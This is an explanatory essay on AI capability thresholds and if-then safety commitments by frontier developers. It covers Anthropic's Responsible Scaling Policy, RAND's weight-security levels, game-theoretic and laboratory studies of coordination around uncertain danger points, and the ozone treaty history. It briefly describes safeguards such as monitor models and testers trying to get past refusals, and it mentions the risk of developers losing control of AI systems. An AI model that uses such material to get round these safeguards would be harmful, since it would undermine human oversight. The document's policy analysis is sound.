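# Capability thresholds and joint action on AI safeguards by governments and companies

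## The theory and the terms it uses

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability that people choose in advance as the point where stronger safeguards should begin. AI companies started publishing such thresholds in 2023, for abilities such as helping a novice build a biological weapon or carrying out long, risky tasks without human help. The first purpose of a threshold is to constrain the company that adopts it. Some of the people behind the early thresholds also hoped that when a model reached a clearly dangerous level, the danger would be plain enough for rival companies and governments to adopt safeguards together.

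Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, gave an unusually explicit account of this hope in February 2026, when it released the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules on catastrophic risk that dates from September 2023. It had originally wanted its own staff to treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model. It had also wanted competitors to copy the policy, so that companies would compete to be safer (a "race to the top") and lawmakers would have rules to borrow. When its models reached an important capability threshold, Anthropic hoped to protect them and then use what it had learned about their abilities to press other companies and governments to act. At the highest thresholds, it expected to need safeguards that no company could provide alone, and it hoped that "the world would clearly see the dangers" and that governments would help put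 those safeguards in place.

By 2026 Anthropic judged that the consensus part of this theory had mostly not worked, partly because its tests gave ambiguous results, though events later that year reopened the question.

### What a developer promises

RAND (2024), a US research organisation, defines frontier models as those that match or exceed the most capable models of their day. Frontier developers are the companies that train them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they hold what the model has learned. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while processing a thousand tokens (words or pieces of words) with a finished model costs less than half a cent. Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model.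 The thief can also run it without the developer's restrictions.

Safeguards are measures that reduce the harm a model can do. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) divided the dangers into those that arise when people use a model and those that arise from merely possessing one. Filters against misuse address the first kind, and protection from theft addresses the second. Testing before release is also a safeguard, and developers learn from it which other safeguards they need.

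An if-then commitment ties safeguards to a capability threshold. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, described its general form in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will hold the model back until they are. In his main example, capability X is the ability to help someone produce and release a catastrophically damaging weapon, such as a biological one. A model has this capability if its advice would give a person with a college education, no deep expertise in the subject, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend a substantial chance of success (Karnofsky suggests more than 10 percent).

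Once a model can do this, Y has two parts. First, the developer may offer the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from getting such advice. That might mean training the model to refuse, using a second AI system to watch for dangerous requests, and paying a team of testers to try to get past these safeguards. Second, the developer must store the weights so securely that a terrorist group would be very unlikely to obtain them, because anyone who holds the weights can undo the refusal training. A developer that cannot do both should neither deploy the model nor keep it, and in practice it would probably have to pause development when the warning signs appeared.

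Anthropic's version used a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle pathogens. A chess program is at the first level, and Anthropic placed its best model of 2023, Claude 2, at the second. The third level, ASL-3, covered models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, where "catastrophic" meant something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic left the fourth level and above largely undefined because nobody had built such systems yet. It promised to pause if it became able to build stronger models before it could meet the standard for their level. Anthropic activated the ASL-3 rules in May 2025, with classifiers that screen what users ask and what the model answers.

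All of this depends on being able to tell whether a model has capability X. An evaluation is a test or study for that purpose, and Karnofsky's primer for the Carnegie Endowment ranks the options by how directly they bear on the weapons example. The ideal experiment would give novices a laboratory and the AI model, and count how many of them produced and released a weapon, compared with a control group that had no access to the AI. Nobody can run that experiment, but researchers can approximate it by having people attempt the hardest steps with a harmless stand-in for the pathogen. Even this is fairly expensive and slow. They can also have a human expert play a future AI over a chat channel, see where the novices need help, and build quicker tests from the transcripts. When Karnofsky wrote, researchers usually used the much simpler method of asking the model questions about biology and chemistry.

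It is reassuring when a model fails the cheap question-and-answer tests, because a model that cannot answer the questions would make a poor weapons adviser. But a model that answers them all might still be a poor adviser, just as a well-read student may be useless at a laboratory bench.

### Thresholds and danger points

A threshold is a line that people draw to try to mark the danger point, the level of ability at which serious harm becomes likely. They may draw it in the wrong place, so a model that has crossed the threshold is not necessarily dangerous.

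Anthropic deliberately set its 2023 evaluations to trigger somewhat below the level of capability that worried it. It planned to retest each time a model's effective compute (a measure of training effort that counts better methods as well as more hardware) grew fourfold, and it aimed for a sixfold safety buffer so that training could continue while the tests ran. A model could therefore trigger the evaluations without being dangerous by the company's own reckoning. The thresholds also depended on choices that were sensible but could reasonably have been different. For autonomous behaviour, Anthropic listed five sample tasks, one of which was to write a simple worm that spreads across undefended machines on a test network. It would count a task as passed if the model managed it once in ten tries, and the threshold as met if the model passed half of the tasks.

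The rest of the gap comes from ignorance. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed six thresholds, or "tripwires", across weapons, cyber operations, persuasion and automated AI research. He looked for threats with a nontrivial chance of doing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion, and acknowledged that setting the thresholds required educated guesses. To refine them, he suggested "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could practically run, such as having the model walk an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. Even a model that passed might be unable to do real harm, because controlled tests differ from real conditions. Karnofsky argued that developers should still assume the dangerous ability was probably within reach and act accordingly, since no further practical test could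 rule it out.

The point at which a model becomes dangerous can also shift as defences change, even if the model stays the same. Tight controls on DNA synthesis might stop a would-be attacker who has excellent advice. If AI makes fraud easier, banks may improve their detection before losses grow large. Anthropic allowed for this in 2023 by measuring risk against current defences, so that a model might drop to a lower level as those defences improved. It added that the existence of other companies' dangerous models would not count as an excuse.

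For a company that only wants to protect its own models, an early threshold is the cautious choice. If it proves too early, the company wastes some effort and irritates some customers. But an early threshold is less useful for persuading others, because the company must ask rivals and legislators to accept real burdens on the strength of a test it designed to trigger before the danger arrives. In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), the first general account of such policies, METR (a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, then called ARC Evals) already worried about evaluations that would constantly give false alarms. A threshold late enough to convince sceptics, however, may be too late to prevent the harm. The theory needs a threshold that is both early enough and convincing enough, and there may not be one.

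### Two claims in one theory

Anthropic's account contains two predictions about other people's behaviour.

The first prediction is that evidence from testing models against a capability threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. Anthropic gave the example of models that could support the production of biological weapons from end to end. It would apply safeguards to its own models (unilateral action), then use its findings to argue that other companies or governments should require the same safeguards (multilateral action). The prediction can come true gradually, as individual competitors or legislatures are persuaded. If it fails, Anthropic's own models still have their safeguards, but this protects the public less than it might seem, since an attacker can use a model from a company that did not adopt them.

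The second prediction is that by the time models reached the highest thresholds, the world would recognize the danger and coordinate. At these thresholds, a developer cannot adopt the safeguards first and persuade others afterwards, because it cannot put them in place alone. If the rest of the world has not coordinated by then, the company must stop or continue without the safeguards it once called necessary. The account is much less detailed about how this recognition would happen. Presumably, either the persuasion at lower thresholds would have accumulated, or the capabilities would be so striking that no one needed persuading. If the capabilities were enough on their own, the second prediction could come true even if the first failed.

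The requirements for protecting model weights from theft could go far beyond what one company can meet alone. RAND interviewed about thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, then defined five security levels to match five classes of attacker. The highest, SL5, describes a system that could plausibly thwart most top-priority operations by the most capable cyber powers. Outside production use, the weights would be kept on a network with no outside connection. Everyone with access would work under supervision. The developer would produce its own software and hardware or get them from extremely reliable sources, and would maintain eight independent layers of security. If something critical broke in the isolated network, engineers could not simply plug in a device to find the fault, even if customers were waiting.

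RAND concluded in 2024 that "Achieving SL5 is currently not possible" and that the full set of measures "will likely require assistance from the national security community." Anthropic quoted this in 2026 to show why the upper levels of its old policy might be impossible without collective action. Its 2023 sketch of the fourth safety level had already called for making theft prohibitively costly for states, even with help from a significant number of employees and from the model itself, and Anthropic expected this to take years of planning. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, from May 2026, is a first attempt to turn RAND's description into a standard for AI data centres.

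RAND's experts disagreed most about these upper levels, which complicates the example. Some thought the measures of SL3, two steps down, would be enough against every attacker. If they are right, a determined company could manage alone and the second prediction matters less. Others thought no system could ever seriously hinder the top state agencies, in which case even help from the government would not be enough. At least for theft, the case for coordination depends on the truth lying somewhere between these views. That seems likely, but it is a judgement about attackers whose abilities are mostly secret.

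### Agreeing on conditions instead of risks

The wider argument for if-then commitments began with the fact that people disagree about AI risk and may do so for a long time. METR published its account of this argument a week after Anthropic's first policy took effect, and addressed it both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it was too early to worry. If the tests were accurate, development would halt only where dangerous abilities appeared, so both groups could expect the results to prove them right.

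A month later, Karnofsky (2023) made the political case for conditional policies in *We're Not Ready*. He put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI above 10 percent if AI powerful enough for this arrived soon on the existing path, and wrote that if everyone shared his views there would be a global pause backed by regulation. (He also disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.) Since not everyone did, he feared that pushing for an immediate pause would produce one that left out some countries or had loopholes that rewarded the least careful developers. He thought conditional policies offered a chance for "wide consensus that pausing under certain conditions would be good". Once people had accepted that some conditions would justify a pause, they could revise the list later.

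As with a bet, people with different expectations can agree to the same if-then commitment. Suppose one official expects that within a year models will be able to coach a novice through making a bioweapon, and another expects this never to happen. Both can sign, because the first expects the commitment to bring in important safeguards soon, while the second expects to pay only for some testing.

This works well for disagreements about timing, but less well for some of the others that Karnofsky hoped to bridge. *We're Not Ready* also mentions people who accept that the risks are real and near but think them fairly small, and who care more about the United States staying ahead of other countries. The arrival of a dangerous capability would not surprise them, so it would give them little reason to change their minds. They object to the "then" half of the commitment. Also, a sceptic who signs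 because they expect never to have to act on the commitment may well start to dispute the test once action is required.

METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and described them as practice for regulation. Karnofsky also thought that, in the long run, the framework would need regulation "and likely even international coordination." By September 2024, sixteen companies had said they would publish frameworks of this kind. In the Carnegie Endowment primer published that month, Karnofsky sketched a possible timetable. Voluntary commitments would spread for a year or two, formal standards and outside audits would follow, and regulation might become practical in as little as two years or so.

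Karnofsky's theory differs somewhat from Anthropic's. He wanted people to agree on the conditions before any model met them, and wanted that agreement to become standards and law. In Anthropic's account, much of the persuading happens when a model reaches the threshold. The two theories are compatible if the agreement comes first, because a government that has already accepted that a given capability calls for certain safeguards needs only to be shown that a model has the capability. Without that agreement, a company with alarming test results has to win arguments about what the results mean and what to do at the same time, while its competitors are still releasing models.

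In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic told the British government that it was "unilaterally adopting" its policy and would like all frontier developers to have one. A unilateral commitment is a promise that an actor keeps whatever the others do. The danger is that careless companies will overtake careful ones that slow down. METR therefore suggested an escape clause, which lets a developer relax its promise if rivals press ahead without equivalent safeguards. Under METR's version, a developer could invoke the clause only after exhausting the alternatives, including intensive lobbying for regulation, and would then have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Anthropic's first policy had a narrower exception, reserved for an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state whose recklessness threatened imminent global catastrophe. Ordinary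 commercial competition, the pressure a company was most likely to face, did not obviously qualify.

### The five steps

For a capability threshold to bring about joint action, five things have to happen.

1. A model acquires a dangerous capability, such as the ability to coach a novice through making a pathogen.
2. Someone measures it. The evaluation has to come out clearly enough to act on, and it may instead land in what Anthropic calls the "zone of ambiguity", where tests can show neither that a model's risk is low nor that it is high.
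3. People who did not run the tests believe the finding, and believe that it means danger. These are rival executives, officials and legislators, many of whom have reasons to doubt a company's claims about its own product. A warning incident (a real event, short of catastrophe, that shows a danger was not hypothetical) may move them more than a test result does.
4. Those people agree on a response. Private conviction is not enough for this. Two companies may each be alarmed and each suppose that the other is not, in which case neither has much reason to hold back. What they lack is common knowledge, where everyone knows a fact, knows that the others know it, and so on.
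5. They keep to the agreement when it becomes expensive. That usually takes verification, meaning some way of checking that the parties are doing what they promised.

The theory as a whole can be less likely to succeed than any single step in it. If each of the five steps had, hypothetically, an 80% chance of success given that the earlier ones succeeded, all five would succeed only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Someone can therefore find every step plausible and still expect the theory to fail.

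The arithmetic is too pessimistic in one respect, because the steps need not come in order. Governments can negotiate thresholds before any model is near them, as Karnofsky wanted, and a bad enough incident can convince people of the danger without any evaluation. But the arithmetic may also be too optimistic, because doubts about the last step can affect the fourth. Even a government convinced of the danger may refuse to sign if it expects its rivals to cheat.

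## How a known danger point changes the incentive to act alone

A company that holds back a model for three months of extra testing loses sales and perhaps its lead, while most of the benefit goes to other people. If the testing stops someone from making a pathogen, everyone is safer, including the staff of competing companies that did no testing. Economists call this a collective action problem. All the companies would be better off if they all adopted the safeguard, but each does better still by leaving it to the others, so they adopt too little of it.

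Anthropic hoped that a visible danger would change this. In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, the economist Scott Barrett (2013) had already worked out when fear of crossing a dangerous line should make countries cut their emissions, even if their treaties lacked strong enforcement. He wrote soon after governments agreed that warming should stay below 2°C. The reasoning also applies to other groups that must hold back together to avoid a disaster. Barrett's own examples are space debris, antibiotic resistance and overfishing.

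### A danger point that everyone can see

Suppose there are N actors, and each decides how much restraint to exercise. One unit of restraint might be a week's delay. A unit costs the actor c and brings a benefit b to every actor in the group, including the one that paid. The danger point enters as a quantity Q, the total restraint that keeps the group on the safe side of it. If the group's total falls short of Q, every actor suffers a loss X. An actor's payoff is then:

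b × (the group's total restraint) − c × (its own restraint) − X if the total is below Q

(In Barrett's original version each extra unit costs more than the last. Constant costs, which Barrett used in later work, make the arithmetic easier.)

Without a danger point, if c = 1 and b = 0.1, an actor loses 1 and gains 0.1 from each unit of its own restraint, so nobody exercises any. A group of ten actors would gain 1 in total from that unit, which only offsets the loss, so the group is no worse off without restraint. A group of twenty would gain 2 in total, but each actor would still do best by exercising none. The twenty-actor case is a prisoners' dilemma, a game in which each player does best by not cooperating, whatever the others do, although all would gain if everyone cooperated.

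The model now includes a danger point at Q = 150, and each actor loses X = 15 if the total falls short of it. If each actor supplies 15 units, the group just reaches 150. An actor that drops out saves 15 and gives up 1.5 in benefit to itself, a gain of 13.5. But the total falls to 135 and the actor loses 15, which leaves it 1.5 worse off, so it stays in. Supplying one unit less is even less attractive, because it saves only 0.9 and still brings on the whole loss. As Barrett puts it, "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe," so nobody has to police the arrangement.

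There is a second stable outcome, in which nobody restrains and everyone loses 15. No actor gains by restraining alone, since supplying all 150 units would have a net cost of 135. The known danger point has turned the prisoners' dilemma into a coordination game, where each actor wants to hold back only if the others will. The actors still have to settle on the better outcome, and Barrett argued that treaties are very good at this. If one party left, the other nine could cut their own total to about 133 units and leave the deserter to supply the missing 16.7, which is more than the 15 units it left to avoid supplying. The deserter would just about find this worth doing, because its net cost would be 0.9 × 16.7, or 15, the same as the loss it would prevent. Since it can foresee all this, it has no reason to leave. The threat works only if the nine can bind themselves to it. Barrett relied on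 the rule of international law that treaties are binding, and companies that have only published similar policies have no equivalent.

The loss from crossing a known danger point must also be large enough to make countries cooperate voluntarily. In a version of the model with twenty countries and rising costs, Barrett found that avoiding the catastrophe was worthwhile for the group once the loss to each country reached 50, but that each country would willingly do its share only if the loss reached about 421. Between those figures, the countries still face a prisoners' dilemma, even though they all know exactly where the danger point is.

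### Uncertainty and disagreement

Suppose instead that the danger point in the ten-actor example could require any total from 100 to 200, all equally likely. The group should supply 200, because each extra unit costs 1 and is worth 2.5 to the ten actors combined. But one more unit reduces the chance of disaster by only one in a hundred, which is worth 15/100 = 0.15 to a single actor. Adding the ordinary benefit of 0.1 gives 0.25, against a cost of 1, so each actor cuts back. Once the total falls below 100, disaster is certain and a unit is worth only 0.1 to each actor, so they cut back to nothing. Each actor loses 15, though each would have preferred that everyone supplied enough to rule out disaster.

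If the possible danger points cover a range of width w, one unit is worth b + X/w to the actor who supplies it. Actors have an incentive to hold back only if this is at least c, so w can be at most X/(c − b). In the example, this limit is 15/0.9, or about 16.7. The actors would therefore need to know the danger point to within roughly 8 units either side of 150, or less than 6 percent. If the range is a little wider, they have no incentive to hold back.

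Barrett's version with rising costs is just as sensitive to uncertainty about the danger point. If the danger point is known to be 600, a loss of about 421 is enough for countries to coordinate to avoid it. If it lies somewhere between 590 and 610, they would coordinate to rule out catastrophe only if the loss was at least 8,703. The loss that would justify ruling out catastrophe for the group as a whole rises only from 50 to 55. Uncertainty therefore removes most of each country's own reason to cooperate, even though the group has at least as much reason to cooperate as before.

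Uncertainty about the size of the loss is much less harmful. Suppose everyone knows the danger point is 150, but the loss could be anything from 10 to 20. The average is still 15, which is more than the 13.5 an actor would save by dropping out, so an actor that goes by averages behaves as before. A company might therefore persuade others to act without knowing whether an AI-assisted attack would kill thousands or hundreds of thousands, if everyone agreed on which models would make one possible.

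This result depends on the actors sharing the same average, and disagreement can be much more damaging than shared uncertainty. An actor that sees only a one-half chance that the harm is real expects to lose 7.5 but saves 13.5 by dropping out, so it drops out. It would stay only if it were at least 90 percent sure of the harm (13.5/15 = 0.9). Once it leaves, the remaining nine must supply 16.7 units each. Each would now save exactly 15 by leaving, which equals the loss it fears, so staying is no better than leaving. If a second sceptic leaves, the other eight would need to supply 18.75 units each. Leaving would then save each of them 16.9, more than the loss they fear, so the arrangement collapses and the harm is not prevented, even though eight of the ten actors are completely convinced of the danger.

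The margins in this example are thin, but a larger loss makes restraint more stable. If X were 30, an actor would stay in with only 45 percent confidence. If it were 90, restraint could hold even when the danger point might lie anywhere from 100 to 200. Barrett pointed out that if the expected loss were unlimited, coordination would be unnecessary, because every country would do everything it could to reduce the risk whatever the others did. This is some comfort to people who think that advanced AI might kill everyone, but the prospect of such a loss restrains only actors who believe it is possible, and people disagree about how bad the worst case could be.

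### What happened in the laboratory

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested the theory on 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, who played a game for real money in groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips, which stood for restraint, and another €20 that they could not spend on chips. A student's first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, each student proposed a group target and pledged to buy a number of chips. Everyone saw the proposals and pledges, but neither was binding.

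Ten groups played each of four versions. In the first, the students knew that the group needed 150 chips and that failure would cost each of them €15. Eight of the ten groups avoided the loss. In the second, the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, and all ten groups avoided it. In the third, the group could need anything from 100 to 200 chips, and a computerised wheel set the number after the students had bought their chips. Nine groups bought too few to have any chance, and the tenth had a 7 percent chance. In the fourth, both the loss and the requirement were uncertain, and three groups had a chance of between 9 and 20 percent. All four groups that had a chance in the last two versions failed once the wheel set the requirement.

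When students knew the danger point, 98 percent of them bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. Both failures in that version happened because one player bought far fewer than they had pledged. When the danger point was uncertain, students pledged nearly 16 chips each on average and bought fewer than 8. This was still more than the zero that the theory predicts, and more than a third of students bought exactly the ten cheap chips. Companies could similarly adopt the inexpensive AI safeguards and leave the expensive ones to somebody else.

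Cooperation was easier in the game than in the worked example above. Fifteen chips cost €6 and returned €0.75 to the buyer, so dropping out saved only €5.25, about a third of the loss it would cause. The high success rate with a known danger point therefore comes from a fairly easy case.

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) then tested how wide the range of possible danger points could be before cooperation failed. With these prices, X/(c − b) is 15/0.95, or 15.8, so cooperation should survive a range 10 chips wide and fail with one 20 chips wide. The results matched this prediction. With a danger point between 145 and 155, four groups out of ten made themselves completely safe, and the other six had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding the loss. No group avoided the loss when the range was 140 to 160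 or 135 to 165. The study also reports results for 150 and for 100 to 200, but these match the 2012 figures and apparently come from the same groups, so they do not count as a replication.

Other researchers have found weaker effects. In *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds*, Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2014) had groups of six play a ten-round game. Each player started with €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each round. If the fund ended up too small, everyone lost 90 percent of what they had left. When the players knew the fund needed €120, all ten groups reached it. When the requirement could be anything from €0 to €240, with equal odds, groups contributed €101 on average.

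The lower success rate owes more to the size of the range than to free riding. Contributing €100 would have maximised the group's expected winnings, so even a perfectly cooperative group would have accepted a better-than-even chance of disaster. Guaranteeing safety would have taken every euro the players had and left them with nothing to protect. The players in this version gave far more than self-interest called for.

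A third version of the game is closer to AI, because the players did not know the odds either. Before the game, one student in another room distributed 52 balls among the possible danger points in any pattern, without knowing what they were for. The average group contribution fell to €83, and none of the ten groups reached €120. Groups' stated targets were a poor predictor of what they went on to contribute, and their first-round contributions were a much better one. The group that contributed the least overall, €26, had given €6 in the first round, while the group that contributed the most, €118, had given €14. Afterwards, 40 percent of the players said they had given less than planned because others had given little, compared with 3 percent of those who knew the danger point. Dannenberg and colleagues concluded that early action matters because its cost makes it believable. This modestly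 supports unilateral commitments, at least those that visibly cost the company something.

Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, used a similar game with 240 people in Western Australia to test whether late information can restore cooperation. All the groups facing uncertainty began knowing only that the danger point lay between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some unexpectedly learned that it lay between $84 and $156, and others that it lay between $108 and $132. The vaguer warning did not help. After the sharper one, contributions rose sharply, and the average chance of avoiding the loss was 61 percent, compared with 42 percent for groups that got no warning. With only ten groups of each kind, this difference could easily be due to chance. Only two of the ten groups that received the sharper warning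 paid the $132 that would have guaranteed safety, though this was just $22 per person.

The result hardest to reconcile with the theory comes from Vienna, where Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024), in *One bad apple spoils the barrel*, ran a close variant of the Magdeburg game with 580 students. When the contributions of the ten players added up, as in the earlier games, uncertainty made little difference. Six of ten groups succeeded with a known danger point of 150, while the average chance of success was 50 percent for groups facing a range of 100 to 200 and 74 percent for groups facing a range of 140 to 160. The theory can explain the result for the narrow range, because the expensive contributions cost half as much as in Magdeburg, which moves the dividing line from 15.8 to about 33, but it cannot explain the result for the wide range. Carlsson and colleagues noted that their students mostly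 kept their pledges, and that the Magdeburg students had played five practice rounds in which they could learn how others behave, but could not say whether this explained the difference.

In another version of the game, the smallest individual contribution decided the outcome. Ninety percent of groups succeeded when they knew the danger point, but the average chance of success fell to 15 percent when it was uncertain. Most players still contributed generously, but a few gave little or nothing, and the others could not make up for them.

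| Experiment | How contributions counted | Average chance of avoiding the loss: danger point known | Danger point uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrett and Dannenberg, one round | Added up | 80% | Under 1% |
| Dannenberg and colleagues, ten rounds | Added up | 100% | About 42% |
| Hurlstone and colleagues, ten rounds | Added up | 90% | 42% |
| Carlsson and colleagues, one round | Added up | 60% | 50% |
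| Carlsson and colleagues, one round | Smallest decided | 90% | 15% |

(The table gives the widest range that each experiment used, and the known odds where there was a choice.)

These experiments support the claim that people can coordinate around a known danger point when they can talk to each other. There is less support for the claim that uncertainty destroys cooperation, because the near-total collapse seen in Magdeburg did not recur when other researchers changed the design. People can also be more cooperative than the theory predicts. *Cooperation in the face of thresholds, risk, and uncertainty* (Rocha, Schill and colleagues, 2020) reports that 256 Colombian fishers, on average, kept cooperating when they faced thresholds.

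AI misuse, though, is probably closest to the version in which the smallest contribution decides the outcome, since an attacker can turn to the least protected model. Uncertainty did a lot of damage in that version.

### Being sure about the others

So far, each actor in the worked example has assumed that the others will hold back. Suppose instead that an actor is certain about the danger but unsure about the others. If the other nine hold back, its own 15 units save it from the loss of 15. If any of them does not, it gives up a net 13.5 for nothing. It should therefore hold back only if it is at least 90 percent sure that all nine others will. If it treats their decisions as independent, it needs to be almost 99 percent sure of each one, since 0.99 to the ninth power is about 0.91.

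Ten actors can all privately believe in the danger and still do nothing, even if each learns that the others believe in it too. If company A knows that B is alarmed but suspects that B doesn't know A is alarmed, then A should expect B to hurry ahead, and so has reason to hurry too. The same doubt can arise at each further level of what one company knows about the other's knowledge. Common knowledge removes all these doubts. A public announcement is the usual way to create common knowledge, because everyone who hears the announcement can see that the others hear it too.

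The Vienna students played once without any communication and once after they had all seen everyone's pledges. With a known danger point, the share of successful groups rose from 30 to 60 percent when contributions were added together, and from 30 to 90 percent when the smallest contribution determined the outcome. The pledges were non-binding, and the students learned about one another from them but nothing new about the danger.

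In economics, the theory of global games describes what happens when actors have slightly different private information. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced it in 1993, and Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin later applied it to attacks on currencies. A small example can show its surprising conclusion.

Two companies must each decide whether to delay a release. A company that delays gains d, which is larger the more dangerous the models are, but loses 10 if its rival releases. A company that releases gets 0. When d is below 0, each should release whatever the other does. When d is above 10, each should delay even if the other does not. When d is between 0 and 10, the companies are in a coordination game, where each does best by making the same choice as the other. If d is 4 and this is common knowledge, both can delay and gain 4 each.

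Now suppose each company sees only its own, nearly exact estimate of d. A company whose estimate is just above 0 knows there is about an even chance that its rival's estimate is below 0, in which case the rival will certainly release. Delaying would cost 5 on average and gain almost nothing, so the company releases. A company with a slightly higher estimate must then also expect an even chance of facing a rival that releases, so it releases too. The same reasoning applies to each higher estimate up to 5, where the gain from delaying covers the expected cost of 5. If d is 4, both companies release, even though each is almost exactly right about the danger and knows that delaying together would be better.

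The same reasoning applies downwards from 10, so both companies delay whenever d is above 5. Private information therefore helps cooperation when the danger is great enough and hurts it when the danger is moderate. But the danger needed for cooperation rises with the number of actors who must all take part. With ten actors, one whose estimate lies exactly at the cut-off cannot tell where it ranks among them, so it must treat any number of cooperating partners, from none to nine, as equally likely. That leaves only one chance in ten that all nine will join it. If each actor in the earlier example chose between 15 units and none, the loss would have to be about 135, instead of 13.5, before such an actor held back. This assumes that an actor would hold back alone at some extreme level of danger. Otherwise, it is possible that none will hold back, however great the danger. Carlsson and colleagues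 similarly argued that doubt about others matters more in larger groups, especially when one low contributor can spoil the result.

A company that wants its test results to change what its rivals do should therefore publish them openly, so that each rival knows the others have seen them. Private briefings might convince every rival of the same facts but leave each one unsure whether the others are convinced.

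### How well this fits AI

A known danger point changes the incentive to act alone only if it is a fact about the world. Crossing a capability threshold does not in itself cause any particular loss. Barrett and Dannenberg thought climate negotiators had wanted a threshold based on science because a political one would not have been credible. Governments agreed on 2°C, but their pledges fell well short of meeting it. An AI developer can likewise announce an exact threshold, but if its tests give ambiguous results, its competitors will still have to guess where the danger begins.

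AI also offers a prize for being first, which the chip games did not. Suppose an actor that drops out while the others hold back also wins customers or a military lead worth P. It would then get 13.5 + P, so any prize above 1.5, a tenth of the loss, is enough to break the agreement. The prize is also likely to be largest when everyone else is holding back. But how strongly it tempts an actor depends on the kind of harm. If the danger is that developers lose control of their systems, a known danger point would still deter the actor, because the winner would lose the prize along with everything else. The winner may keep most of what it gained if the danger is instead that a terrorist uses the model.

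In the model, X is the loss to the actor that makes the decision. A company whose model helped to cause a pandemic might face ruinous lawsuits, but it cannot lose more than it is worth, and the public's loss could be thousands of times greater. A national government bears far more of the harm to its own people. If governments and companies believe equally in the danger point, fear of it should therefore move governments more readily.

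The actors are also unequal. This can be manageable when contributions add up, because the group can ask less of a reluctant member. An actor that stands to lose only 9 will still supply 10 units, and the other nine can cover the remaining 140 at a net cost of 14 each, which is less than the 15 they would lose. The group can't compensate in this way when the outcome depends on the least careful actor. The small number of frontier developers is more encouraging, because with the costs and benefits that Barrett assumed, an agreement among three or fewer parties can hold even without a danger point. But developers a year or two behind eventually reach the same capabilities, and there are more of them.

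The danger point for AI moves as defences change. If an improvement reduces the restraint that the group needs from 150 units to 130, one actor can drop out and the group will still be safe, because the other nine contribute 135. An actor that only expects such an improvement already has a reason to stop contributing. Defences may get worse relative to attackers, for example if a method for removing a model's safeguards spreads. Either possibility widens the range of uncertainty about the danger point, and in the worked example the actors keep up their restraint only while that range is narrower than 16.7. Hurlstone and colleagues noted that nobody had yet tested the effect of a warning that the danger point was nearer than people had thought. They suggested it might spur groups to act or make them "choke under pressure."

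Waiting for the danger point to become clear also has a drawback because, as Barrett observed, the warning signs of a tipping point appear only as it gets close, when stopping in time is expensive. If the cost of restraint in the example rose from 1 to 2, dropping out would save 28.5, and the agreement would fail even if everyone knew exactly where the danger point was.

When the harm from crossing a danger point is too uncertain to deter anyone, the actors can create a penalty of their own. Barrett joked that a doomsday machine, set to go off at a specified level of greenhouse gases, would solve the problem. The practical equivalent is a penalty for staying outside an agreement, such as the trade restrictions in the treaty that protects the ozone layer. A known penalty can turn the prisoners' dilemma back into a coordination game even if nobody knows where the danger point is. People do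 not always take that option. Barrett and Dannenberg (2017), in *Tipping Versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good*, let groups choose between a prisoners' dilemma and a game with a lower best outcome that was easier to sustain. Many groups kept choosing the prisoners' dilemma, and they did worse than the groups that eventually switched.

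## What earlier dangers show about evidence and agreement

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty with those trade restrictions, in 1987, before scientists had established that the chemicals it restricts were doing any damage. In 1946, a year after atomic bombs had destroyed two Japanese cities, governments could not agree on any control of nuclear weapons. So whether countries act together cannot depend only on how clear the danger is. It also depends on what the safeguards cost and whether each side can check on the others.

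### Ozone: a treaty before the proof

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable, nontoxic chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans, foam and electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that their stability was a problem. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and frees chlorine. One chlorine fragment can destroy up to 10,000 molecules of ozone, the gas that shields the ground from harmful ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans later that decade, and world production dipped. The US government scientist Daniel Albritton recalled in *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion* that for a while it seemed the problem might go away without further action, but production then began to rise again.

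In May 1985 three British scientists showed that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen considerably (Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin, 1985, *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction*). Modellers had expected little change for at least another decade. By 1984 the layer above the Halley research station was only about two-thirds as thick as in earlier decades, according to UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*. The three scientists suggested that chlorine could account for the loss in the extreme cold of the polar winter, but they had not proved it, and other scientists had competing theories.

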